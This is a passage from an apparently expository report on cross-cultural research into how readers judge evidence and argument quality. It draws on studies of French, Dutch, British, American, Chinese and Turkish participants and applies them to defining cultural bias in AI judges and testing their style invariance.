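The Dutch students found professors from a relevant field more persuasive than professors from an irrelevant one, and strong statistics more persuasive than weak ones. The French students showed no reliable difference in either case. The difference between the countries was statistically significant for both kinds of evidence, although it accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation for professors and 1 percent for statistics. It also held when Hornikx analysed the results claim by claim, so it was not due to one or two unusual claims.

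The weak version of the statistical evidence has both a smaller sample and a much lower percentage than the strong version (35 percent rather than 78). A reader could take 35 percent to mean that the claim is false for most people, so we can't tell whether the Dutch students were responding to the sample size or the percentage. Neither version includes results for a comparison group, which a strict reader would want before believing either.

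### Why the French students differed

Hornikx used two scales to test whether deference to professors explains the difference between the French and Dutch students. Four items measured how much people like to have expert information, and ten measured right-wing authoritarianism, which earlier research had connected with power distance. The two groups scored about the same on both scales, so neither trait can explain the difference. But the authoritarianism scale was not very reliable among the Dutch students (internal consistency was 0.60, where 1 is perfect), so it might have missed a modest difference.

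Two other results also count against deference as an explanation. The irrelevant professors were no more persuasive in France than in the Netherlands. The countries differed mainly in how much more persuasive the relevant professor was, and his advantage was larger among the Dutch. The French students were also just as unmoved by the quality of statistics, where there was no professor to defer to.

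Hornikx considered whether the French students had read less carefully and relied on a rule of thumb such as "there is an expert, so it must be probable". But the two groups scored alike on a scale of how much people enjoy thinking, which was the experiment's only indicator of motivation.

The best lead comes from the students' answers to questions at the end of the booklet. On a five-point scale, Dutch students rated the expertise of relevant professors at 3.30 and of irrelevant ones at 2.33. The French ratings were 3.02 and 2.61, a gap less than half as wide. Hornikx suggests that French schools teach pupils to regard teachers as omniscient, which would explain why the French students credited professors with knowledge outside their field. This explanation fits their higher rating of irrelevant professors but not their lower rating of relevant ones. The two groups also used the ends of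 rating scales differently, so small differences between these averages may mean little.

When asked directly, though, the French students did recognize better evidence. They considered the relevant professors more expert, and when they had to choose which result better proved that an effect is general, they tended to pick 78 percent of 314 people over 35 percent of 46. Dutch and French students also agreed in Hornikx's *Comparing the Actual and Expected Persuasiveness of Evidence Types* (2008), where 174 of them ranked the four types by how persuasive they expected other people to find them. Both groups put statistics first, followed by experts, explanations and anecdotes.

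The French and Dutch students therefore seem to share much of their standard for judging evidence but to differ in how far it affects their beliefs. Suppose researchers check an AI judge against a panel of French students and a panel of Dutch students. The panels may well agree if they are asked which evidence is better (soundness), but if they are asked how far each argument changed their minds (persuasiveness), they may disagree about whether a professor's field should affect the judge's ratings.

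### Germany, India, Turkey, Britain and the United States

Hornikx and ter Haar (2013) later used Hornikx and Hoeken's approach in Germany and found, in *Evidence Quality and Persuasiveness*, that participants were not sensitive to the quality of statistics. Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation*, note that this result seemed to fit another of Hofstede's measures, uncertainty avoidance, on which Germany scores higher than the Netherlands. If that explanation were right, Germans who scored higher on uncertainty avoidance as individuals should have been less sensitive to quality than the others, but they were not.

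Karaslaan and colleagues report that a 2011 experiment repeated the French finding with Indian participants, who were less sensitive than the Dutch to whether an expert's field was relevant. But a more recent review lists only France and Germany as places where earlier experiments had found no significant effect of quality. These accounts can both be right if the Indian participants responded to quality, but less strongly than the Dutch. In Turkey, a 2022 experiment with 307 participants found that people accepted claims more readily when the arguments from authority and from statistics were good.

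Nobody had run this kind of test on British or American participants until an experiment published in 2024. The researchers recruited 231 British and 237 American adults through an online platform that pays participants. They first screened 50 claims to find ones that people in each country considered neither probable nor improbable, because people with firm opinions tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion. The evidence followed the pattern of earlier experiments. For the claim that computer games improve people's sense of direction, for example, it was either the opinion of a professor of game research or linguistics, or a study that found the effect in 78 percent of 314 people or 35 percent of 46. The researchers also chose surnames that were about equally common in the two countries, cities of about the same size and universities of about the same prestige.

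British participants accepted claims more readily when the evidence was good, and Americans showed no significant difference. The published test results can be put on a common scale by dividing the average difference between good and poor evidence by the standard deviation of that difference across people:

| Participants | Relevant over irrelevant professor | Strong over weak statistics |
|---|---|---|
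| Dutch students | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| French students | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| British adults | 0.14 | 0.37 |

For both kinds of evidence combined, the British figure is 0.33 and the American figure is 0.11. Many researchers would call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium on this scale. Each figure is uncertain by a little more than 0.1 in either direction, so the true French effect could be as large as the British one for professors.

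The researchers pooled their results with those of similar experiments. Across 26 comparisons, the average correlation between the quality of an argument and acceptance of its claim was 0.197, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.146 to 0.248. Quality therefore accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in acceptance. The total of 5,052 participants counts some people more than once, because they judged arguments based on both professors and statistics. Counting each sample once gives 18 samples, 3,345 people and nearly the same correlation, 0.211.

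The researchers take this as support for universal norms of good argument. It shows that good evidence helps on average, but the confidence interval describes that average, not the spread between countries. An average of 0.2 could come from a similar small effect everywhere or from a larger effect in some countries and none in others. The experiments also share much of their material, so if 35 percent of 46 people is a poor way to represent weak evidence, the flaw affects the results from every country where it was used.

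### Is there a Western standard?

British and American readers responded differently to evidence, even though their countries share a language and much of their intellectual history, which suggests that Western readers have no common standard for evidence. The direct comparison between the two countries was significant (p = 0.009), so the difference is more than one country's effect reaching significance and the other's narrowly missing it. Most of the difference probably comes from the strong British reaction to statistics, since the British effect for professors alone was nearly as small as the American effect for both kinds of evidence.

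The American result could also be due to chance. The effect was in the expected direction and fairly close to significance (p = 0.08). If the true American effect were 0.2, an experiment with 237 people would still fail to detect it about one time in eight, and we should expect one or two such misses among 18 samples. The researchers found no cultural reason for the result. Failure to notice the professors' fields can't explain it either, because the Americans rated the expertise of relevant professors at 3.68 out of 5 and that of irrelevant ones at 2.78.

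Other research suggests that Americans do object to poor appeals to authority when asked to rate the argument itself. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Half of its bad arguments used evidence that partly contradicted the claim, and the other half appealed to authority. In research with the same two kinds of bad argument, participants rated good arguments highest and the appeals to authority lowest. They also preferred arguments for things they already believed.

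So the American experiment weakly suggests that Americans ignore the quality of evidence, and somewhat more strongly that they respond to it less than the British do. Given this result and the French-Dutch gap, "Western" is too broad a category for describing how people respond to evidence. Researchers who recruit raters in one Western country can't assume that they respond like raters in the others. It is less clear whether the standards themselves differ or only people's reactions to them. Hornikx left that question open, and Karaslaan and colleagues later examined it with Turkish and English participants.

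### Personal benefits, group benefits and what other people do

Cultural differences also appear in appeals that have little to do with the quality of evidence. *Persuasion and Culture* (Han and Shavitt, 1994) treated the United States as an individualistic culture, which stresses personal goals and independence, and Korea as a collectivistic one, which stresses the group. American magazine advertisements appealed more often to personal success, independence and individual benefits, while Korean ones appealed more often to harmony, family and benefits to the reader's own group. When Han and Shavitt showed people in both countries advertisements of each kind, those offering individual benefits were more persuasive in the United States, and those offering family or group benefits were more persuasive in Korea.

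Differences between the countries were strong for products that people usually buy and use with others, and much weaker for products that they buy and use alone. *The influence of culture on advertising effectiveness in China and the USA* reports a similar pattern for Chinese and American audiences. Families share a school rule about phones, so such a difference might also appear in responses to a letter to parents about it. "Your daughter will get better grades" might then work better with American parents, and "our children will learn together in peace" with Korean ones.

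A broader test gives less support to the distinction. A multinational company tested 256 television commercials in 23 countries, and the effects of individualistic and collectivistic appeals did not differ between emerging and developed markets. This division of markets overlaps with Han and Shavitt's division between individualistic and collectivistic cultures but is not the same.

The advertising results also differ from those about professors and sample sizes. A linguist's opinion on computer games is weak evidence for everyone, but a benefit to the family is a better reason for someone who cares more about the family. A Korean reader and an American reader who respond differently to the same advertisement may therefore both be reasoning well.

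Writers can also appeal to consistency, by reminding readers of what they did before, or to peer behaviour, by telling them what people like them have done. Cialdini, Wosinska and colleagues (1999), in *Compliance with a Request in Two Cultures*, asked students in Poland and the United States whether they would take part in a marketing survey without pay. Half first considered how often they had agreed to such requests, and the other half considered how often their peers had. Both kinds of information influenced students in both countries, but their own history had more effect on the Americans and their peers' history had more effect on the Poles.

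Cialdini and colleagues also measured how individualistic or collectivistic each student was. These personal orientations explained most of the difference between the countries. An individualistic Pole might therefore respond more like an individualistic American than like a collectivistic Pole.

Appeals to consistency don't follow a simple pattern across countries either. In the foot-in-the-door technique, a person who wants a large favour first asks for a small one, because people who have agreed once tend to agree again. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that when the original experiment was repeated in 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in neighbouring Poland.

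### Students and countries

Many participants in these experiments were students, who are taught and graded by professors, so their reactions to a professor's opinion may reflect their university more than their country. The French and Dutch participants mostly studied arts subjects. The French group also had more women (81 percent, compared with 70 percent of the Dutch group), and women in the experiment responded less to the quality of evidence than men did, but this difference is too small to explain much of the gap. The British and American adults, who were 38 years old on average, avoid the problem with students, but people who regularly answer surveys for money may read differently from other people.

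Workplace research suggests that differences between countries extend beyond campuses. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey by Michael Morris and colleagues that asked Citibank employees in four countries what made them feel obliged to help a coworker. The branches had much the same structure but hired mostly local people. Americans thought mainly about whether they owed the coworker a favour, and Germans about whether the official rules required them to help. Spanish employees considered whether the coworker was connected to their friends, while Chinese employees considered whether the coworker was connected to their own unit, especially to someone senior in it. The German and Spanish answers differed, so this too is a difference within the West.

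Country is a rough measure of culture, and Schultze and Chen (2025) show in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* how relying on it can mislead. In an experiment on how far people revise an estimate after hearing someone else's, Hugo Mercier and colleagues had found that Japanese students followed advice more than French students did, and more often adopted it completely. But some questions were about the year Marilyn Monroe died or the Empire State Building was finished. The Japanese students' first guesses were much less accurate, and people who know less about a question have good reason to take more advice, whatever their culture.

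Schultze and Chen designed a task that requires no local knowledge. Participants estimate a value from several imperfect measurements, see another person's estimate and then decide whether to change their own. If both people have the same number of measurements, the best policy is to give the two estimates equal weight. Chinese participants moved further toward the other person's estimate than German participants did, mostly because they averaged the two more often. Both groups gave the other person's estimate too little weight, so the Chinese participants, who deferred more, were closer to the best policy.

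Even a fair task doesn't show which part of a culture produces a difference. A researcher who suspects deference to authority can check whether the two countries differ in deference, and whether the more deferential people in each country show the effect more strongly. The explanation for the French-Dutch difference failed the first check and the German explanation failed the second, while Cialdini and colleagues' explanation largely passed. In 2011, Hornikx attributed part of the French students' response to professors to their schooling and greater obedience to authority figures, but that doesn't explain their indifference to the quality of statistics.

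## Whether cultures reason by different standards

French and Dutch students largely agreed about which evidence was better, although the evidence changed their beliefs by different amounts. Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that people in East Asia and the West reason by different principles, so an argument can be good by one region's standard and poor by the other's. If so, researchers could not use one reference panel to check an AI judge's verdicts on soundness for everybody. But other researchers have struggled to replicate the best-known experiments behind the claim. More recent work suggests that people can apply the same rule to an argument and still disagree about it because they trust its source to different degrees.

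### Choosing a side or finding a middle way

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), Peng and Nisbett argued that when two claims seem to contradict each other, Westerners tend to choose a side and Chinese people tend to look for a middle way. Suppose one study finds fewer interruptions in schools that ban phones, and another finds no difference. Peng and Nisbett call it differentiation when a reader decides that one study is right and discounts the other, and dialectical thinking when the reader assumes that both contain some truth, perhaps because bans only work in some schools.

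They traced the difference to old ideas about the world. Aristotle's logic holds that no statement can be both true and false (the law of noncontradiction) and that every statement is one or the other (the law of the excluded middle). Chinese folk belief, as they describe it, holds that everything changes, that opposites such as strong and weak exist together in everything, and that nothing makes sense apart from its relations to other things. Nisbett, Peng and colleagues later proposed a wider theory in *Culture and Systems of Thought* (2001), contrasting "holistic" thought in East Asia with "analytic" thought in the West.

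Peng and Nisbett's first two studies compared proverbs that contain an apparent contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", with proverbs that do not, such as "'For example' is no proof". About 12 percent of the proverbs in a Chinese collection were contradictory, compared with fewer than 3 percent in an American one. Chinese and American students at the University of Michigan then rated how well they knew, understood and liked each proverb and how often they used it. The Chinese students preferred the contradictory Chinese proverbs, and the American students preferred the American proverbs without a contradiction. Because people may simply like what they grew up with, Peng and Nisbett repeated the test with Yiddish proverbs, which they expected to be unfamiliar to both groups. The Chinese students again rated the contradictory proverbs higher than the Americans did, but the groups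 did not differ on the rest.

In the third study, students explained two everyday conflicts and suggested what to do about them. In one, grown-up daughters were rejecting their mothers' values. Among the Chinese students, 72 percent found fault on both sides and looked for a compromise, compared with 26 percent of the Americans. The difference is large, but it concerns how to settle a quarrel. Someone who wants a mother and daughter to compromise may still think that a factual claim is either true or false.

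The fourth study came closest to what an AI judge does. Students read two arguments for the same conclusion and said which was more persuasive and which they liked more. In one pair, both arguments were against Aristotle's belief that heavier bodies fall faster. The logical version was Galileo's argument that if Aristotle is right, a heavy body with a light one on top of it should fall faster than the heavy body alone, because together they weigh more. But it should also fall more slowly, because the light body would slow the heavy one down. Both can't be true, so Aristotle must be wrong. The dialectical version was that Aristotle had ignored the surroundings. If the heavy body falls in wind and the light one in still air, the weather will determine their speeds.

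A second pair consisted of arguments for the existence of God, one based on the need for a first cause and the other on the need for someone who can see every perspective at once. Students answered two questions about each pair, so they could choose the dialectical argument up to four times. Chinese students chose it 2.22 times on average and Americans 1.56 times. So the Chinese students were nearly evenly split between the two kinds of argument, and the Americans leaned only moderately toward the logical kind.

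The arguments about falling bodies also differ in more than style. Galileo's argument shows that Aristotle's own assumption leads to a contradiction. The other argument shows at most that weather matters as well as weight, which Aristotle could have accepted. A student who preferred the other argument may have been using a different standard of argument, or may just have been thinking about real objects in real air. The study covered only two topics, too few to separate these explanations.

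In the last study, 102 students at Michigan and 136 at Beijing University rated how strongly they believed research findings. The findings came in pairs that seemed to conflict. In one pair, a survey linked smoking with being thin among female college students, while a biologist claimed that heavy doses of nicotine often make people overweight. Some students read only one finding from each pair and others read both. Both groups, American and Chinese, agreed on which finding in each pair was more plausible. Americans who read both findings believed the more plausible one more strongly than Americans who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both rated the more plausible finding lower, and the less plausible one higher, than Chinese students who had read only one.

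Peng and Nisbett regard both reactions as mistakes. People should not become more confident in a plausible claim after seeing evidence against it, or in an implausible claim after seeing evidence for a more plausible rival. The study therefore seems to have found two different errors rather than two standards of good reasoning. The Chinese students could also believe both findings without rejecting the law of noncontradiction, because Peng and Nisbett had deliberately paired findings that could both be true.

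The five studies also provide weaker evidence than five independent studies would. The same 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students took part in the studies of Yiddish proverbs, everyday conflicts and arguments, so if these students were unusual, the results of all three would be affected.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

In 2006, psychologists at Texas A&M University repeated the test with the same Yiddish proverbs on 34 American students and 19 Asian graduate students, mostly from Taiwan and China. Both groups preferred the contradictory proverbs to the others, and the size of this preference did not differ reliably between them. Both groups also considered them wiser, and the preference shrank once the researchers controlled for perceived wisdom.

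The researchers then used 20 new proverbs, chosen so that the contradictory and ordinary ones were equally pleasing in their phrasing. Neither group preferred one kind over the other. This suggests that how much people like a proverb may depend a lot on how it sounds. With only 19 Asian participants, though, the experiment had roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

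*Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), by Hugo Mercier and four colleagues, challenged more of the original work. They tested alternative interpretations of two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new test of the theory. Overall, their Chinese and French participants behaved similarly. An American group might have behaved differently, since Western countries differ in how they respond to evidence. But Peng and Nisbett's explanation relies on Aristotle's influence, which was no weaker in France than in the United States.

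In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst and his coauthors compared Japanese and French participants whose own view conflicted with someone else's. Both groups showed the same bias toward their own position, although the Japanese should have given more ground if East Asians look for a middle way. The researchers explain this as a universal defence against deception, because a person who readily gave way to every conflicting claim would be easy to mislead.

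Supporters of the theory interpret the evidence differently. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction*, a 2010 review, concluded that a substantial amount of research had repeated and extended the core finding. It described that finding as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and constantly changing, with dialectical thinkers more common in East Asia. PsyPost's *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* describes a more recent meta-analysis, co-authored by Peng, that compares countries' average scores for the "dialectical self". Much of Africa and South Asia had too little data for a good comparison.

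These positions conflict less than they seem to. People in East Asia may well be more willing to describe themselves, or the world, as changeable and full of contradictions, but we can't infer from this how they would judge an argument that contradicts itself. Someone who says "I am both shy and outgoing" can still object when a witness gives two incompatible accounts of the same evening.

A preference for compromise may also have a social cause. Kim and Markman, in *The effect of cultural differences in fear of isolation on dialectical reasoning*, suggest that East Asians prefer dialectical thinking more than Westerners do because they have a greater chronic fear of isolation. If so, a person might choose the middle position to stay on good terms with both sides, whatever they think of the arguments.

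### What people gain from a discussion

Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, proposes that people evolved the ability to reason so that they could persuade others and evaluate what others tell them. This would make the basic skills of argument common to all human populations, so people in every culture should benefit from arguing with each other. If some cultures lacked a standard for recognizing good arguments, their members should gain little from it. Mercier has a stake in the answer, as Peng and Nisbett do, since evidence that whole cultures manage without argument would refute his theory.

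His review considers several apparent exceptions. People without schooling often seemed unable to solve simple syllogisms, a problem the psychologist Alexander Luria studied in remote parts of Uzbekistan. Later research found that such people could solve them almost perfectly once they accepted the unusual terms of the task. Some scholars claimed that East Asian languages and teachings left little room for argument, but Mercier points to elaborate argumentation in Chinese culture. He concludes that both Easterners and Westerners can reason analytically or holistically when the situation calls for it.

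Researchers have also tested the prediction about discussion directly. In one experiment, Japanese participants did significantly better on a standard logical problem in groups than they had alone. A follow-up, *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan* (Boku, Yama and Mercier, 2018), gives further evidence that discussion helps. *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (Castelain, Girotto and colleagues) reports the same kind of improvement in two studies of indigenous Maya in Guatemala, whose way of life is very different from that of the students in most such experiments.

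Castelain and colleagues explain the benefit by two features of reasoning. People who think alone tend to look for support for what they already believe, so they rarely catch their own mistakes. But they can evaluate other people's arguments well, and in a group someone else can supply the argument they need. Young children already show signs of this ability. Young Japanese children tended to follow a strong argument over a circular one, much as Swiss and Maya children had in earlier research.

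In a second experiment with Japanese adults, participants estimated the weights of various animals alone, then saw a partner's estimates, discussed them with the partner, and finally estimated alone again. The discussion improved their estimates, but only the final private ones. The researchers thought that participants had deferred to their partners to preserve harmony, even when they knew that this would not make the answer more accurate. If so, what people said during the discussion did not reliably show what they had learned from it.

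These experiments are good evidence against the idea that some cultures can't recognize a better argument. However, they used questions with correct answers, such as logic problems and the weight of an animal, and a person who solves a logic problem can show the others why the answer is correct. Whether a school should ban phones depends partly on what people value, so nobody can prove the answer in that way. People from different cultures might agree about logic problems and still disagree about what makes a good letter to a head teacher.

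### Rules for discussion and rules for belief

The Japanese participants seem to have followed one norm when they gave way to a partner and another when they decided what to believe. Theorists of argument similarly distinguish procedural norms from epistemic norms. Procedural norms govern how people conduct a discussion, such as who has to defend a claim and which moves are out of order. Epistemic norms govern how far evidence should change a person's beliefs. A court that bars a witness from repeating gossip is applying a procedural norm, while a juror who hears the gossip anyway and gives it little weight is following an epistemic one.

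Karaslaan and colleagues argue that procedures should vary more between societies than epistemic norms do. Societies agree on procedures by convention, so there is no reason to expect the same ones everywhere. Epistemic norms come mainly from logic and probability theory, and mathematics is presumably the same in every culture. They add that procedures designed to find the truth might grow more alike over time, although procedures also serve other purposes, such as keeping the peace.

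The best-known procedural rules for argument come from pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam. It treats an argument as an attempt to resolve a disagreement and counts a move as a fallacy if it breaks a rule of the discussion. Attacking an opponent's character, for instance, is a fallacy because it can prevent the opponent from putting forward a view.

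Van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested whether ordinary people accept these rules, and collected the results in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009). Participants read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the last speaker's contribution was. Dutch participants generally rated fallacious moves as less reasonable than sound ones, and the pattern was broadly similar when the researchers repeated some of the tests in other European countries and in Indonesia. So at least some procedural norms may be shared more widely than their conventional origin would suggest.

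Other procedural preferences do seem to vary. Peng and Nisbett cite research by Kwok Leung in which Chinese participants were more in favour of settling disputes by mediation and bargaining, because they thought this reduced ill feeling, while Americans were more likely to favour adversarial methods. People can agree that insults are unacceptable and still disagree about whether two sides should confront each other at all.

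### Turkish and English-speaking readers

If epistemic norms are universal, differences between countries in how people respond to evidence need another explanation. Karaslaan and colleagues looked for one in Turkey, partly because of its language. An English speaker can say "There was a storm" without explaining how they know, but a Turkish speaker has to choose a verb ending that shows whether they saw the storm, inferred it from the damage, heard about it or assumed it from general knowledge of the climate. Making this choice all day might lead speakers to pay more attention to where evidence comes from.

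The participants were 114 students at two universities in Ankara and 100 native English speakers from Britain or the United States, recruited online. Each read 36 short dialogues on one of four topics, such as whether cloning is dangerous. In every dialogue, one character leaned toward a claim, and another encouraged him to be certain of it and cited a source. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the first character should now be. Because participants were judging what someone else should believe, their ratings are closer to judgments of soundness than to measures of persuasion.

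The dialogues differed in how strongly the character believed the claim at the start, whether the claim was positive or negative, and how reliable the source was. Turkish volunteers had earlier sorted documentaries and academic publications as reliable, news websites as moderately reliable, and polling companies, politicians and internet advertisements as unreliable. The dialogues also differed in whether the wording marked the evidence as direct, as reported, or not at all. The Turkish texts marked evidence with verb endings, and the English ones marked reported evidence with phrases such as "apparently" and "I gather".

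The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities, so that 0 became 0.5 and 10 became 1. Turkish participants rated arguments from unreliable sources 0.61 on average, and English speakers rated them 0.68. For reliable sources, the averages were 0.80 and 0.79 respectively. That difference was not significant in the standard analysis, but a second analysis did detect it. This counts against the idea that English speakers were just being polite, because politeness should have raised their ratings for reliable sources too.

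The markers affected only the Turkish group. Turkish participants gave arguments an average rating of 0.69 when the wording marked the evidence as direct, 0.68 when it marked it as reported and 0.66 when it had no marker. It is a little surprising that they rated arguments marked as hearsay higher than arguments with no marker. Among English speakers, the three averages were about 0.71 or 0.72, so they evidently didn't rate arguments lower for words like "apparently".

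### One rule and two verdicts

To test whether the groups' ratings reflected the same epistemic norm, Karaslaan and colleagues fitted a model to them. The model uses Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating a belief in response to evidence. One argument for the rule is that people whose beliefs break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument seems to apply in any culture, since it is hard to imagine one in which people should accept a certain loss.

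The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Let r be the probability that a source is reliable. Let h be the chance that a reliable source would give the argument if the claim were true, and f the chance that it would do so if the claim were false. The model assumes that an unreliable source is as likely to give the argument for a false claim as for a true one, with a probability of 0.5 either way. The rule is then:

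new odds = old odds × [h × r + 0.5 × (1 − r)] / [f × r + 0.5 × (1 − r)]

If r is 0, the fraction equals 1 and the argument doesn't change belief, which makes sense for a source that answers at random. If r is 1, the fraction is h / f. Between these extremes, more trust in the source means a larger change in belief.

The rule determines how to combine the numbers but not what they should be. When the researchers fitted the model, the average r for unreliable sources was 0.242 in the Turkish group and 0.398 in the English-speaking group. For reliable sources, the values were 0.925 and 0.895.

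Suppose that a Turkish and an English reader both start out undecided, with a belief of 0.5 in some claim, which means odds of 1. Both think that a reliable source would give the argument with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. They now hear it from a weak source. For the Turkish reader, the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.242 + 0.5 × 0.758, or 0.597. The bottom is 0.1 × 0.242 + 0.5 × 0.758, or 0.403. The new odds are therefore 1.48, which corresponds to a belief of 0.60. The same calculation with the other values of r gives:

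| Source | Reader | Trust in the source (r) | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turkish | 0.242 | 1.48 | 0.60 |
| Weak | English | 0.398 | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| Strong | Turkish | 0.925 | 6.69 | 0.87 |
| Strong | English | 0.895 | 6.04 | 0.86 |

The readers disagree about the weak source even though both followed the rule exactly. They nearly agree about the strong one, and the small gap there may not be real, because the fitted trust values for reliable sources did not differ significantly between the groups. In the model, the slightly higher Turkish ratings for reliable sources come from the markers rather than from greater trust. When the evidence had no marker, the two groups' ratings of arguments from reliable sources were about the same.

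Karaslaan and colleagues suggest that the English speakers may have been more gullible, but that depends on how reliable the sources are. A student in Ankara who distrusts polling companies and a reader in London who has some trust in them may both be right about the companies they know. The experiment used sources that Turkish volunteers had classified, without asking the English speakers to classify them. When an AI judge disagrees with a reference panel about an argument, it would be useful to ask the panel how far they trust the argument's source before concluding that the judge reasons differently.

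This approach might also explain part of the gap between French and Dutch students, if a professor's field affects trust less in France. Cultures could then differ widely in their verdicts even if everyone had the same idea of what evidence is.

### What a good fit can show

The model fitted both groups well, accounting for an average of 73 percent of the variation in each Turkish participant's ratings and 70 percent in each English speaker's. The researchers also fitted it to half of each group and used the result to predict the other half's average ratings. These predictions accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the Turkish group and 80 percent in the English-speaking group. The researchers concluded that Bayes' theorem may be a universal norm of argument, but they called this conclusion tentative and said it needed testing in a broader range of cultures.

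That caution is warranted because two groups are a small sample of cultures, and both were made up of people used to reading and answering questionnaires. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to culture. The Turkish students were 19 on average and took part in class, while the English speakers were 34 on average and were paid to take part online. Karaslaan and colleagues thought it safe to combine British and American participants because the two countries share a language and a legal tradition, but the later experiment on professors and statistics found that British participants responded more to good evidence than Americans did.

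The model is also flexible, with 11 adjustable values for each participant's 36 ratings, including a separate trust value for each of the three kinds of source. If a group responds unusually to one kind of source, the model can usually fit this with a different trust value. It would fit poorly only if responses broke Bayes' theorem itself, for example if belief in a claim rose after evidence against it. Peng and Nisbett reported roughly this pattern in their American students, so their finding, if it could be repeated, would count against the idea that everyone follows Bayes' theorem.

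A good fit for one rule doesn't rule out others, and the researchers did not report fitting a rival. Suppose people used a cruder method, in which they work out what they would believe if the source were certainly reliable, then average that with their original belief, giving the new belief a weight equal to their trust in the source. For the undecided readers in the table, this gives exactly the same answers as Bayes' theorem. The model assigned participants initial beliefs between about 0.55 and 0.59, not far from undecided. With a starting belief of 0.57 and the same values of 0.9 and 0.1, the two methods never differ by more than 0.01, too little for this experiment to detect.

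Bayes' theorem and averaging differ much more in their predictions for sceptics. A person who gives a claim a 10 percent chance and half trusts the source should move to 21 percent by Bayes' theorem, because a surprising claim is also a reason to doubt whoever makes it. Averaging would take the same person to 30 percent. An experiment with sceptical characters could therefore test whether Turkish and English-speaking readers really share the Bayesian rule, but the character in these dialogues always began by leaning toward the claim.

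## What counts as cultural bias in an AI judge

A reader in Ankara and a reader in London can reach different verdicts on the same argument without either being biased. An AI judge that disagrees with one of them, or that scores Version A of the phone argument higher than Version B, isn't necessarily biased either. To call such a difference cultural bias, researchers have to show what caused it and say what the right score would have been.

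### The argument for concern

The worry about AI judges rests on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Communities differ in their rhetorical norms.
2. AI judges learn mainly from one set of these norms.
3. They therefore give higher scores to texts that follow those norms.
4. The extra score does not reflect soundness.
5. So AI judges misjudge some writers and choose badly for some audiences.

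Research on writing, evidence and reasoning partly supports the claim that communities differ in what they count as a good argument. Training affects which essays readers like, but nationality and first language predict their tastes poorly. The claim would be doubtful if readers with very different training gave the same ratings to carefully matched texts.

To show that AI judges learn from one set of norms, researchers would need to know who wrote the training texts and who supplied the preferences. Ideally, they would also show that a judge's scoring changes when those people change. But a judge can be biased even without this evidence. If it marks essays down without good reason for stating their thesis late, the writers lose the same marks whatever the cause. Knowing the cause would help researchers predict which styles will lose marks and fix the problem.

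Experiments are needed to show whether judges give conforming texts higher scores. Comparing essays by writers from different backgrounds isn't enough, because the essays also differ in their grammar and supporting reasons. A model's training data can't settle the question either, because a model trained mostly on one kind of essay could still follow a rubric instruction to ignore the order of an argument.

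The gap that a style penalty creates between two communities' average scores depends on how common the style is in each. As an invented example, suppose a judge takes off 1.5 points for a late thesis, and 60 percent of writers in one community delay their thesis while 30 percent in another do. The penalty would make the average scores differ by 1.5 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 0.45 points. If the shares are close, as they may well be for Japanese and American students, the averages will hardly differ, but each writer who delays the thesis will still lose 1.5 points.

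### Whether soundness depends on culture

The philosopher Siegel (1999) argues in *Argument Quality and Cultural Difference* that standards of soundness do not vary by culture. On his view, the quality of an argument is how well its premises support its conclusion, whoever evaluates it. If each culture did have its own standard, an extra score might reflect soundness by one standard and not by another.

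Opponents such as Richard Rorty hold that nobody can step outside their own culture to find a neutral standard. Siegel agrees, but argues that people can still criticize and improve their standards from within. For example, a child who knows only whole numbers will say that there is no number between 1 and 2, but will know better a few years later. Similarly, logicians at Harvard in the 1870s accepted reasoning that philosophers there now call the gambler's fallacy (the idea, for instance, that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads). Siegel's main objection is that anyone who argues that argument quality is relative to culture offers reasons meant to convince people in other cultures too, and so already assumes that it isn't relative.

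Schwed (2024), in *On the Question of Epistemic Norms in Argumentation*, replies that norms of reasoning grow out of particular histories and languages. Western science, for example, relies on empirical evidence and often dismisses ancestral knowledge. Schwed concludes that Western norms are neither neutral nor universal, but not that they are invalid. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that people justify claims against a background of beliefs that varies with context.

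Siegel's objection is strong against someone who says that no reason carries any weight outside its own culture. It is weaker against Schwed, who could answer that his reasons are good for readers who share enough of his background. The dispute matters less for much of the research on AI judges. Moving a thesis from the first line to the last doesn't change the premises or the conclusion, and it is hard to think of a plausible standard of support by which this would weaken the argument.

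The dispute matters more when writers use different kinds of evidence, such as an elder's testimony instead of a survey. Even if Schwed is right, an AI judge that applies one community's standard of evidence to everyone would still misjudge some arguments, according to the standards of the people who made them.

### Changing the style and keeping the reasons

The invariance test measures how much an argument's score changes when its style changes but its claims, evidence and inferences stay the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI judges, includes a simple version that checks whether a paraphrase gets the same score as the original.

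In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment of this kind on research proposals. They took ideas from 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for instance by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others changed the substance by adding detail, removing support or introducing a logical flaw. Two people checked a sample of 320 rewritten ideas against the originals and found that 93.1 percent kept the scientific substance.

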